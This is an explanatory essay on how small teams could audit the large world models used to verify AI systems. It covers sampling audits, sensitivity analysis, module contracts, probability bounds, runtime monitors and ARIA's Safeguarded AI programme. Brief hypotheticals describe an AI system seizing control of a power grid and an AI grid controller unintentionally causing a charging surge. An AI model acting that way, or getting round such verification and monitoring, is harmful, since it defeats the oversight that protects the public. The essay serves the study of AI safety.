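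Auditors could discover a widespread problem by checking a small random sample of a team's work. If the team would fail on a quarter of its work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, since 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If it would fail on only 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company, and a team can understand a model perfectly and still be wrong about the world. For the barrier, a good first question would be why the line for pump B doesn't mention pump A. An engineer who has seen the wiring could answer in a sentence, but one who approved the program because an AI reviewer raised no objection probably couldn't.

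## What changes when the model describes a whole environment?

A model of a whole environment is much longer than a model of a dataset, but several people can share the reading. Adding more people doesn't reduce the other difficulties. Rules that are easy to read one at a time can combine in unexpected ways, there are many more causes that the model might leave out, the model has to predict how people behave, and the environment keeps changing after the auditors approve the model.

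### From four lines to four thousand

The two-pump program has four lines, and a typical model of a dataset has tens of lines. AI systems have also written world models of games and simulated businesses. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modelled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested its system, OneLife, on a survival game. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) modelled a coffee shop and a theme park.

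| World model | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | One storm at a flood barrier | 4 lines |
| WorldCoder, an earlier system | Montezuma's Revenge | Under 100 lines |
| PoE-World | Montezuma's Revenge | Over 4,000 lines, divided into small programs |
| OneLife | A survival game whose state has over 100 entries | One small program for each rule |
| CASSANDRA | A coffee shop | 8 variables, of which it predicts 6 |
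| CASSANDRA | A theme park | Code for the fixed rules, and 6 random variables |

The recommended pace for inspecting code is about 200 lines in a two-hour session. At that pace, one person would need 40 hours to read PoE-World's model of a single game from 1984. A program of a million lines would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Guaranteed-safe AI is meant for much larger systems, such as power grids and epidemics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes write an adequate model by hand if they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. They think this may be impossible for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, in which case a machine would have to write or learn the model.

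### A short model in which the player can fly

A shorter program is quicker to audit, but it may be short because it leaves out something important. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder's program let the player fly freely around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's much longer program represented how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement.

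To build the world model, a language model looked at short stretches of play and wrote hundreds of small programs. Each program encodes a rule, such as "the player dies on touching a skull." Software turns each rule into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on the value the rule predicts. It then weights each rule by how much the rule helps predict the recorded play, and deletes rules with very low weights.

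On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. For single properties of moving objects, such as a skull's speed, the figures were 76% and 58%. Both models work from a list of the objects on the screen. Separate software produces that list, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct the software by hand for each game. An auditor who read all 4,000 lines of PoE-World's model would still not have checked that software.

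A program can also predict the next step well while being wrong about how the system works. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) tested six existing methods, each with three language models, on a two-jointed robot arm. All the resulting programs moved the fingertip as if it floated freely, although its position depends on the joint angles. Anyone who knows how an arm works could find this error by reading the code, because no line calculates the fingertip's position from the joints. None of these programs guided the arm to its target in more than half the trials. Bai and Xiong's own programs succeeded almost every time once those programs included the joints.

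### Two mistakes in OneLife's rules

OneLife divides its program into laws, each with a precondition that determines when it applies and an effect that gives the probabilities of the new values. The law for mining stone, for instance, applies if the player faces stone and has a pickaxe. A language model explored the game for a single life, about 400 steps on average, without knowing the rules or having a goal. It then wrote laws to explain each change it had seen, and software fitted a weight for each law.

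Khan and colleagues tested the model by having it rank 7 to 11 candidates for the next state of the game. One was the true next state and the rest were false, such as a state in which the player makes the wrong tool. The model ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 8.5% for a random model and 10.8% when they fitted the weights by PoE-World's method.

They also used the model to choose between two plans in three situations, and picked the better one each time. The model's estimates were less reliable than the choices based on them. In one situation, a player who attacked two zombies without making a sword first did 1.0 points of damage per second, but the model predicted 1.67. This didn't affect the choice, because the model correctly predicted about 2.0 for the other plan. An error of that size would matter a great deal to a verifier that has to show a probability is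 below a limit.

Khan and colleagues want models that people can interpret, edit and verify, but they did not ask anyone to audit the one in their paper. Its sample laws contain two mistakes that someone who knows the game could spot within minutes. The law for recovering health has a default maximum of 20, although health in the game never exceeds 10. The law for making a stone pickaxe checks that the player has wood and stone, but not that a crafting table is nearby, which the game also requires. A test would miss the health mistake unless it included a player already at full health.

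Other laws can't be judged separately. One law predicts that skeletons stand still, another predicts that they move at random, and both can apply to the same skeleton at once. The model's prediction then depends on the laws' weights, which don't appear in their text.

### Code and neural networks in CASSANDRA

CASSANDRA separates what is certain from what is random. Ordinary code covers the certain part, with separate functions for whether an action is allowed, what it changes, and what changes by itself each day. The random part is a dependency graph, whose arrows show which variables affect which others. A language model proposes the arrows, and a search then looks for a graph that fits the data better and still agrees with the written description of the business. For each random variable, a neural network gives the probabilities of its values. An auditor can see from the graph that customer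 satisfaction affects the number of customers, but can't tell by reading the network whether it raises or lowers that number, or by how much.

In the theme park, 94.5% of the model's predictions about whether an action was allowed were correct. A planner that used the model avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of its runs. When Lymperopoulos and colleagues replaced the graph with one that treated the random variables as independent, only 29% of runs lasted that long.

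In the same comparison for the coffee shop, the planner finished with an average budget of 9,951 with the full graph and 4,853 with the variables treated as independent, yet both versions predicted the next day about equally well. The two barrier programs are just as hard to tell apart using a log of single pump runs.

Good planning results are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because the planner makes a new plan every day and can recover from a bad prediction. A proof about the next 50 days can't be corrected along the way. If errors were independent, a model that gets 94.5% of actions right would get 50 in a row right only 6% of the time.

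The experiments in all three papers measure predictions and planning, not whether people can find the models' errors. Lymperopoulos and colleagues came closest to an audit when they inspected the coffee-shop graph and found a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk. That graph is small enough for a person to check every arrow.

### Correct rules, wrong combination

PoE-World and OneLife combine their rules by multiplication. For each possible outcome, the software raises each rule's probability to the power of that rule's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Suppose a model of the barrier has two rules, each with a weight of 1. One gives a worn pump a failure probability of 0.05, and the other gives the same probability to a pump in high water. Both are correct when only one of the two conditions holds. For a worn pump in high water, the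 model predicts

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.0028

According to the model, a worn pump in high water is 18 times less likely to fail than a pump with only one of those problems. An engineer would expect it to be more likely to fail. Neither rule is wrong by itself, so an auditor who approved them one at a time would miss the error. It would show up in the data only if the log included enough worn pumps in high water, which may be rare.

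A model with 300 rules has 44,850 pairs of rules that might interact. OneLife's design reduces the number to check, because each law predicts only a few quantities and has no influence when its precondition is false. The auditor still has to find the laws that can apply together and work out what they jointly predict.

### Climate models and compensating errors

Climate scientists have worked with this difficulty for decades. Their models consist of modules for the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and so on, and experts can understand each module's design. But the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010) that it is very hard to trace a climate model's failures to particular modules. Modellers adjust the modules until they work well together, often with improvised fixes, and later work builds on those fixes.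 After many layers of adjustment, how well a module performs depends on the rest of the model.

For example, suppose the barrier faces 10 storms a year and each pump fails in 2% of them, but the model has 20 storms a year and a failure rate of 1%. In both cases pump A fails 0.2 times a year, so the model matches the maintenance records. If an auditor corrects only the number of storms, the prediction falls to 0.1 failures a year and the fit gets worse, so a builder that optimizes the score would undo the correction.

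The two errors cancel only for the quantity the modellers used to adjust the model. If the pumps fail independently, the model predicts 20 × 0.01² = 0.002 floods a year, while the true figure is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004. Someone who counted the storms and the failures separately would find both errors. Storms are easy to count, but many modules in a large model describe things that nobody can measure separately.

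### More causes to forget

The missing power supply was one omission in a model of two pumps. A power grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that might share a cause of failure. An auditor who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 8,000 hours, and would still not have considered causes that matter only when three or more components fail together.

The risk also grows if different people check different parts. Suppose a model has 100 modules, and for each one there is a 1% chance that both the builder and the auditor overlook an important cause. If these lapses are independent, there is a 63% chance that the model is missing at least one important cause. Causes that affect several modules are the easiest to overlook, because no single auditor is responsible for them.

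People are among these shared causes. If an AI system in charge of the grid lowered the price of electricity at two in the morning, and thousands of drivers had set their cars to charge when the price drops, the cars would all start charging at once. A model that treats households as independent would predict only a small, smooth rise in demand. The AI system would have caused the surge, and past records would not contain one if nobody had tried such a price before.

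Few readable models of people exist to build on. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that describe their predictions in text and sorts them by subject and form. Its chart lists models in executable code for physical, digital and abstract worlds, but none for social worlds. Researchers have instead modelled people with free text or structured records. An auditor who reads the code of a grid model may therefore find a language model or a neural network simulating the customers.

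### Approval that goes out of date

An audit applies to the environment as it was on the day of the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the mere use of powerful AI systems is likely to create unprecedented situations, so safety assessments should assume that conditions will change.

Some part of a large environment is nearly always changing. If each of 100 modules becomes outdated once every ten years on average, one becomes outdated about every five weeks, and about ten do during a full audit that takes a year. Auditors can recheck the affected modules, but only if someone notices the changes. A new module may also disturb the adjustments that made the old ones work together.

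### Monitoring the whole Earth with one model

A short program can model an enormous subject. The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear tests, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits. Software has to work out from the sensors' signals where and when earthquakes and explosions took place. *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (Arora, Russell and colleagues) proposed a probabilistic model for this task. People designed the model and then calibrated it with data, and it developed into a system called NET-VISA.

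The model described by Arora, in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, covers seismic events, the waves they send through the Earth, whether stations detect those waves, and false detections. In a greatly simplified form, the part that deals with real detections might look like this:

```
for event in events:
    for station in stations:
        if sample(Bernoulli(detection_prob(event, station))):
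            error = sample(timing_error(station))
            arrival = event.time + travel_time(event, station) + error
```

The same lines of code apply to every event and every station, so the program doesn't get longer when engineers add a station. Its length depends on how many kinds of thing it describes. A program that models a power grid could stay short for the same reason, because a grid has many similar transformers and power lines.

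NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system in use at the time and found some that human analysts had missed. The treaty organisation has used it since January 2018 to look for additional events. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that this increased the number of events in one of the organisation's bulletins by about 4.6%.

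The design also suits an audit. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin) describes two separate components, a physics-based model and an algorithm that searches for the most probable set of events. A seismologist can check the model's assumptions without following the search. A later system became more accurate while keeping meaningful variables. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) presents a model that works directly with the recorded waveforms. Its latent variables still stand for physical quantities such as arrival times and amplitudes, and its average error in locating events was a quarter of that of existing systems.

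A short program can still depend on many numbers. The lines in the outline above are easy to check, but most of the knowledge is in the numbers behind `detection_prob` and `travel_time`. *Advances and Status of Generative Modeling for Network Processing at the CTBTO* (2019) describes NET-VISA's model as continuously trained on historical data, so these numbers may also change after an audit.

Seismic monitoring is also easier than most of the tasks that guaranteed-safe AI is meant for. NET-VISA works out what has already happened and doesn't have to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. Earthquakes don't respond to forecasts or prices. Analysts review the events before they publish the final bulletins, so the model's mistakes don't feed directly into decisions. NET-VISA is good evidence that a compact model could cover the physical parts of a power grid, but much weaker evidence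 that one could cover the operators and customers.

### Can anyone build an adequate model?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that world models written by language models may be "interpretable by default", because the language models learned from code by human programmers. The individual laws in OneLife support this, because they have clear names and comments. The claim is much less convincing for a whole model whose predictions depend on hundreds of weights or on neural networks. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a readable world model as one that coding agents can examine and reason about, so researchers who call a model readable don't always mean that people can read it.

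Dalrymple and colleagues concede that interpretability and accuracy may trade off when the model includes people. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and add that such a model would be a general artificial intelligence. They would keep the model readable by using nondeterminism, which means listing what people might do without giving probabilities.

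Some critics doubt that adequate models are possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in the detail a strong guarantee requires, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. His objection is about accuracy, so it would apply even if every line of the model were easy to read.

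Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. If the model included a 29% probability of a shared power supply, for instance, the verifier would correctly give the barrier no guarantee. This works when the builder knows what it is uncertain about. But a program that doesn't model power contains no uncertainty about it, so an auditor has to judge whether the stated uncertainty is large enough.

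They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is partly right, because an AI system that could take control of a power grid would have to predict the grid well. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI system might do. The attacker's knowledge might also be in a neural network that nobody can read. So the argument gives some reason to expect accurate models, but none to expect that people could audit them.

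Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an argument about audit, and it is strong for small models, since anyone who reads the two-pump program can ask why it has no line for power. In a very large program, an explicit assumption can still go unnoticed. OneLife's law explicitly sets maximum health at 20, and Khan and colleagues printed that number in their paper without comment.

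## How could a small team audit a very large model?

A small team can't read all of a very large model, so it has to decide which parts to read and which to check in other ways. Random samples and sensitivity analysis can help it decide. Contracts between modules and upper bounds on probabilities leave less for the team to judge, and monitoring can reveal some mistakes once the model is in use. Most of these methods are poor at detecting causes that the model leaves out.

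### Reading 300 assumptions out of 10,000

Suppose a model of a city's flood defences contains 10,000 assumptions, and an auditor needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about ten months of full-time work. The auditor could instead check a random sample and use it to estimate how many faults the whole model contains.

If *k* of the *N* assumptions are faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of the faults is about

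(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

With 100 faults and a sample of 300, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no faults among 300 assumptions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the assumptions are faulty. That still allows 100 faults in all. Rarer faults take far more reading to find:

| Faults in the model | Readings for a 95% chance of including at least one | Time at ten minutes each |
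|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | 50 hours |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 430 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 1,580 hours |

A small team can get a good idea of how careful the builder was in general by checking a sample of the model, but the sample could easily miss a single fatal mistake.

The table's figures also apply only if the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only 60% of faults, the average for spreadsheet inspectors, could find nothing in 300 readings even if the model had about 165 faults. Even after reading all 10,000 assumptions once, that auditor would have only a 60% chance of catching any given fault.

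If the auditor finds three faults in the sample, the best estimate is 100 faults in the whole model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 290. Correcting those three would leave nearly all the faults in place, so the auditor should return the whole model to the builder. The auditor should draw a new sample after the builder resubmits the model, because a builder who knows which assumptions the auditor will read can fix only those.

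Random sampling also treats all assumptions as equally important. Software can instead list the premises that a proof uses, as Lean does for axioms. If the proof of the flood limit used only 800 of the 10,000 assumptions, the team could read all 800 in 133 hours, though the list wouldn't include causes missing from the model.

### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

Sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions deserve the most reading time. Power-scaling does this for priors by making small changes to them. Analysts can also vary many inputs at once across their full plausible ranges, as researchers did with CovidSim in 2021.

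CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, represents individual people who meet in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020 its results helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 instead of relying on herd immunity. The program has 940 parameters, too many to vary together.

Researchers from other institutions asked Imperial's modellers which parameters mattered, and varied 60 parameters in all. Many of the others, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. Three exploratory rounds narrowed the 60 down to 19. The researchers gave each of these a range based on data or expert opinion, treated all values in the range as equally likely, and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Testing every combination of just three values per parameter would have taken 3^19 runs, or more than a billion.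 Their method needed far fewer because it kept adding runs for the parameters that earlier runs had shown to affect the predictions.

They then calculated how much of the variation in predicted deaths came from each parameter. The first-order Sobol index of parameter *i* is

*S*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ / *V*

where *V* is the total variance of the prediction and *V*ᵢ is the part that comes from varying parameter *i* alone. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms began to isolate. Auditors with a week to spend on CovidSim should probably start with these three.

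The analysis also showed how uncertain the predictions were. The standard deviation of an input averaged about 20% of its mean. For predicted deaths, the standard deviation was 61% of the mean in one scenario and 39% in the other.

Even these wide predictions did not match the recorded deaths well. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The researchers had held some assumptions fixed, including how many people each infected person would infect at the start and how many new intensive-care cases in a week would trigger restrictions. They also couldn't vary processes that CovidSim didn't contain. Ranking all 19 parameters would not have revealed either problem.

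The pumps show why. Let *p* be the probability that a pump fails by itself and *c* the probability that a shared cause stops both. The flood probability is then about *c* + *p*². Suppose *c* could be anything from 0 to 0.0008. The variance divides up as follows:

| Program | Range of *p* | Share of variance from *c* | Share from *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes shared failures | 0.005 to 0.015 | 94% | 6% |
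| Includes shared failures | 0 to 0.03 | 43% | 57% |
| Leaves out shared failures | 0.005 to 0.015 | Not in the program | 100% |

In the last row, an auditor who follows the analysis would study the reliability of individual pumps, which hardly matters compared with the missing cause. The problem in the middle row is milder. The ranking depends on the ranges, so a builder could move an assumption down the list by giving it a narrow range. Auditors need to check the ranges before they rely on the ranking.

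### Contracts between modules

Engineers often divide a large system into modules and give each one an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies how the module will behave as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. One group of people, or a verifier, checks that each module satisfies its contract. The audit team then reads only the contracts and checks that they are compatible.

Here are three contracts for the barrier:

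| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The substation is dry | The power fails in at most one storm in 2,000 |
| Pump A | The pump has power | The pump fails in at most one storm in 100 |
| Pump B | The pump has power | The pump fails in at most one storm in 100 |

A flood requires either a power failure or the failure of both pumps while the power is on. The obvious calculation gives a flood probability of at most

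0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0006

which is below the limit of 0.001. (There is a circle to avoid here, because the substation is dry only if the pumps work, and the pumps work only if the substation is dry. A proof can avoid it by starting with a dry substation and going through the storm minute by minute.)

Now suppose both pumps draw water through the same channel, and debris blocks it in one storm out of 200. Each pump still fails in only one storm in 100, counting failures caused by debris, so all three contracts hold. But both pumps now fail together in about one storm in 200, and the flood probability is about 0.0055, more than five times the limit.

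The calculation treated the two pumps' failures as independent, which none of the contracts guarantees. From these contracts alone, the team can conclude only that both pumps fail in at most one storm in 100. To get a useful result, the team needs another contract for the whole site, such as a guarantee that causes other than the power supply stop both pumps in at most three storms in 10,000. Someone who knows the site has to judge whether that guarantee is true.

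Contracts still save a lot of reading. If the 10,000 assumptions are in 100 modules and each contract is five lines long, the team reads 500 lines. It can also ask what might connect each pair of modules, which takes 4,950 questions instead of the roughly 50 million needed for pairs of assumptions. When an engineer replaces a pump, the team doesn't have to recheck the other modules as long as the new pump meets the old contract and doesn't introduce a new shared cause.

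### Upper bounds instead of exact probabilities

The contract for the site specifies an upper bound on a probability but not its exact value. This is nondeterminism applied to a probability, since the model gives a set of possible values without assigning likelihoods to them.

Add the bound for the power supply, 0.0005, to the bound for other shared causes, 0.0003. Shared failures of all kinds then have a probability *c* of anything from 0 to 0.0008. If each pump also fails separately with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is

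*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01²

This is largest, at just under 0.0009, when *c* is 0.0008. The verifier only has to consider that worst case, and the barrier meets its specification.

The bound is also easier to audit. The auditor needs evidence only that shared failures happen in no more than one storm in 1,250, or about once in 125 years at ten storms a year, whereas an exact value of 0.0003 would require evidence that the number isn't really 0.0001 or 0.0006. The bound also covers causes that nobody has named, as long as all of them together stay below 0.0008. None of the other methods allows for unknown causes in this way, though an engineer still has to decide how large the allowance should be.

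If the model only bounds *c*, leaving its value nondeterministic between 0 and 0.0008, the guarantee holds for every value in that range, even if the value changes from storm to storm in response to the AI system's decisions. A uniform prior over the same range would average high values with low ones and give a flood probability of 0.0005, which would be too low if the true value of *c* were 0.0008.

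ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds research on models of this kind. ARIA wants its theory teams to "soundly over approximate" the systems they model, which means each model should cover everything the real system could do, and possibly more. Ammann wants one framework for both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where people have no basis for choosing a probability.

A world model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting it exactly. Suppose an AI system sets the price of electricity for 5,000 drivers, each with a 7-kilowatt car charger, and the local network has 20 megawatts to spare. Nobody knows exactly how many drivers will plug in when the price falls, so the model can allow any number from none to all. If the AI system cuts the price for everyone, demand could reach 35 megawatts, so the verifier rejects the plan. If it offers the low price to 2,500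 drivers at a time, they need at most 17.5 megawatts, which the network can supply.

That plan is safe only if most of the other drivers wait. If the model allowed them to charge at any time, all 5,000 could start at once whatever the AI system did, and no plan would be safe. The builder therefore has to assume something about people, for example that no more than 300 drivers outside the group ever charge at the same time. Those 300 drivers add 2.1 megawatts, which brings the maximum to 19.6. An auditor can check this limit against charging records much more easily than they could check a theory of how drivers make decisions.

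Bounds can also be too cautious. If no more than a tenth of drivers ever responded at once, a price cut for all 5,000 would add only 3.5 megawatts, and half of them would be waiting for cheap electricity for no reason. Errors in bounds also multiply. If an accident requires three independent failures and each bound is twice the true probability, the calculated risk is eight times too high. A large model with cautious bounds throughout may never pass verification, and its builder will then have a reason to lower some of them. For the barrier, any bound on *c* up to about 0.0009 passes. An auditor who sees a bound just below that figure should check the revision history to see whether it was once higher.

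### Alarms for unexpected observations

Any audit will miss some mistakes, so a team can also check the model while the AI system is running. Monitoring software checks each new observation and raises an alarm if the model gave it a very low probability. Ammann describes this as an extra layer of defence.

A monitor for the barrier works better if it watches harmless, more frequent events than if it waits for both pumps to fail, because by then the city is flooding. Suppose the current in each motor dips briefly in 1% of minutes, and the model treats the two motors as independent. It predicts that both will dip in the same minute about once in 10,000 minutes, or once a week of continuous running. If half of all dips come from a shared supply, both motors will dip together about seven times a day. The engineers would know within a day that the pumps share something, which could take decades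 to learn from a log of pump failures.

This works only if the model predicts motor current. A program that represents each pump only as working or failed makes no prediction to compare with the readings. So when auditors ask a builder what the model leaves out, they could also ask which everyday measurements would show that something is missing, and have the builder add those measurements to the model.

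False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If 1,000 sensors each take a reading every minute, they produce 1.44 million readings a day. If the software raises an alarm for any reading with a probability below one in a million, even a correct model will produce between one and two false alarms a day. Lowering the threshold to one in 100 million reduces false alarms to about one every ten weeks, but the software will miss more real anomalies.

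An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the verifier certifies all three together. For the barrier, the backup might be a diesel pump that starts automatically. The proof for the backup can't depend on the assumptions that have just failed, so the pump should have its own fuel and draw water from a different channel. In an electrical grid, a fault can spread within seconds, too fast for a human crew to take over.

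### ARIA's change of course

People will need software for most of this work, and ARIA has the most explicit plans to build it. In February 2025, the programme that Ammann now directs offered £14.2 million for a system to store and check models, and for user interfaces to go with it. The interfaces were to help experts audit, review and edit scientific models, and update them when someone finds a counterexample. People would also use them to examine sample runs of a proven system for anything that looks wrong, and to monitor whether incoming data agree with the model.

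The call proposed judging the interfaces by how relevant and useful the programme's own research teams rated them. Ratings are a sensible way to find out whether people like the software, but they don't measure whether people find more errors with it. In the experiment with interactive plots, for example, people became more confident even on a question where they were no more accurate.

At that time, ARIA planned to spend another £18 million on AI systems that would use these tools, and to demonstrate the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It dropped the AI part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. The programme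 would instead broaden its tools to cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between the parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA then cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools and gives up on an earlier hope that governments would soon agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

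The thesis is more specific about auditing than the call was. It asks for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct them to the parts of a fast-moving project where they are most needed. The tools are meant to let a small team "reliably steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger group of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Starting with cybersecurity makes the audit problem easier. A firewall's environment consists largely of other software and hardware that people designed, so the assumptions about it are fewer and more precise than those about a river or a city's drivers. Attackers can also test these assumptions. As of early December 2026, Ammann's programme was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams will work in eight-week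 cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system. If the attackers succeed against software with a valid proof, they will probably have found a false or missing assumption, which is what an auditor of a world model looks for. In HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. But success with firewalls would be little evidence that people can audit a model of drivers who respond to prices, since nobody can attack such a model thousands of times in a week.

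For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that the verifier may have to check consistency instead of correctness. In the flood model, software could detect that the river module uses a figure of 20 storms a year while the pump module uses ten. It could also check that units match and that water leaving one module arrives in the next. A large team of modellers could easily make such mistakes, and software can check all 10,000 assumptions for them. This goal is realistic but much weaker than checking correctness. If both modules used ten storms and the true number were 20, the software would find nothing wrong.

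### Tools and early users

People can already build formal models together in CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute, a research non-profit. Ammann lists it among the work that informs her programme. CatColab users draw diagrams with a precise mathematical meaning. In a stock-flow diagram, for example, boxes stand for quantities such as the water in a reservoir, and arrows stand for flows between them.

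In the first half of 2026, CatColab's developers made it possible to build large models out of small ones. In January, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced models that include other models. *CatColab v0.5* (2026) extended this in March to Petri nets, which represent systems as places and the events that move things between them. *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, lets users join models of every supported type by specifying that a variable in one model is the same as a variable in another.

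The June release also draws a diagram of how a model's parts connect. The developers' example is a food chain of grass, rabbits and foxes, built from two copies of a small predator-prey model. Rabbits are the predator in one copy and the prey in the other, and the diagram shows that they are the only link between the copies. An auditor can check the small model once and then concentrate on the link. In a similar diagram of the barrier, an engineer could easily notice that two copies of a pump model had no variable in common, and might well ask about the power supply. The release also keeps a timestamped history of edits and lets users return to any earlier version.

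The June features are for diagrams and differential equations, so CatColab isn't yet a tool for auditing large probabilistic programs. The people who work on it also haven't settled how useful it is for audit. After a workshop on global health, Hosgood (2026) asked in *Why build a categorical model?* what it means to say that this kind of modelling "can help make assumptions explicit".

A small team might have less to check if the software rejected models that break the rules of their subject. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, an essay on formal modelling with language models, points out that spreadsheets and ordinary programming languages accept almost anything, so people need disciplined working habits to change a shared model safely. A modelling language for floods could reject any flow of water without a source, whoever wrote it, so auditors would not have to look for that mistake.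 But it would catch a pump with no power supply only if its designers had required every pump to have one.

A small team could also draw on people with direct experience of a problem, who may name causes that a modeller would leave out. Diagrams let them do so without learning to program. Osgood (2025), an early user of CatColab who runs a public health modelling laboratory in Canada, described a day on which people who had experienced homelessness drew diagrams of its causes. They worked in two teams for about two hours and chose the variables and links themselves, while researchers only guided the discussion. The laboratory planned to use CatColab to find feedback loops in each diagram and then in the two combined. The account describes plans, so it doesn't show how well this worked.

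The company HASH is working on interfaces for people without technical training. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), its founder, Dei Vilkinsons, says that the hard part is choosing how much detail to show. A supply chain that looks like ten steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and different users need to see different amounts of this detail. HASH has also found that company data often leave out the decisions that determine how a supply chain works, because only experienced staff know about them. With support from Ammann's programme, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models. Such interviews take a lot of time, but they are one of the few ways to find a missing cause, and a small team could do them while software checks the code.

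There appears to be no published experiment on whether any of these tools helps people find more errors. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant errors in a large model, including some missing causes, and give half the auditors the new tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of errors found, they would need about 30 auditors in each group, each looking for five planted errors. They would need somewhat more auditors if some are much better than others.
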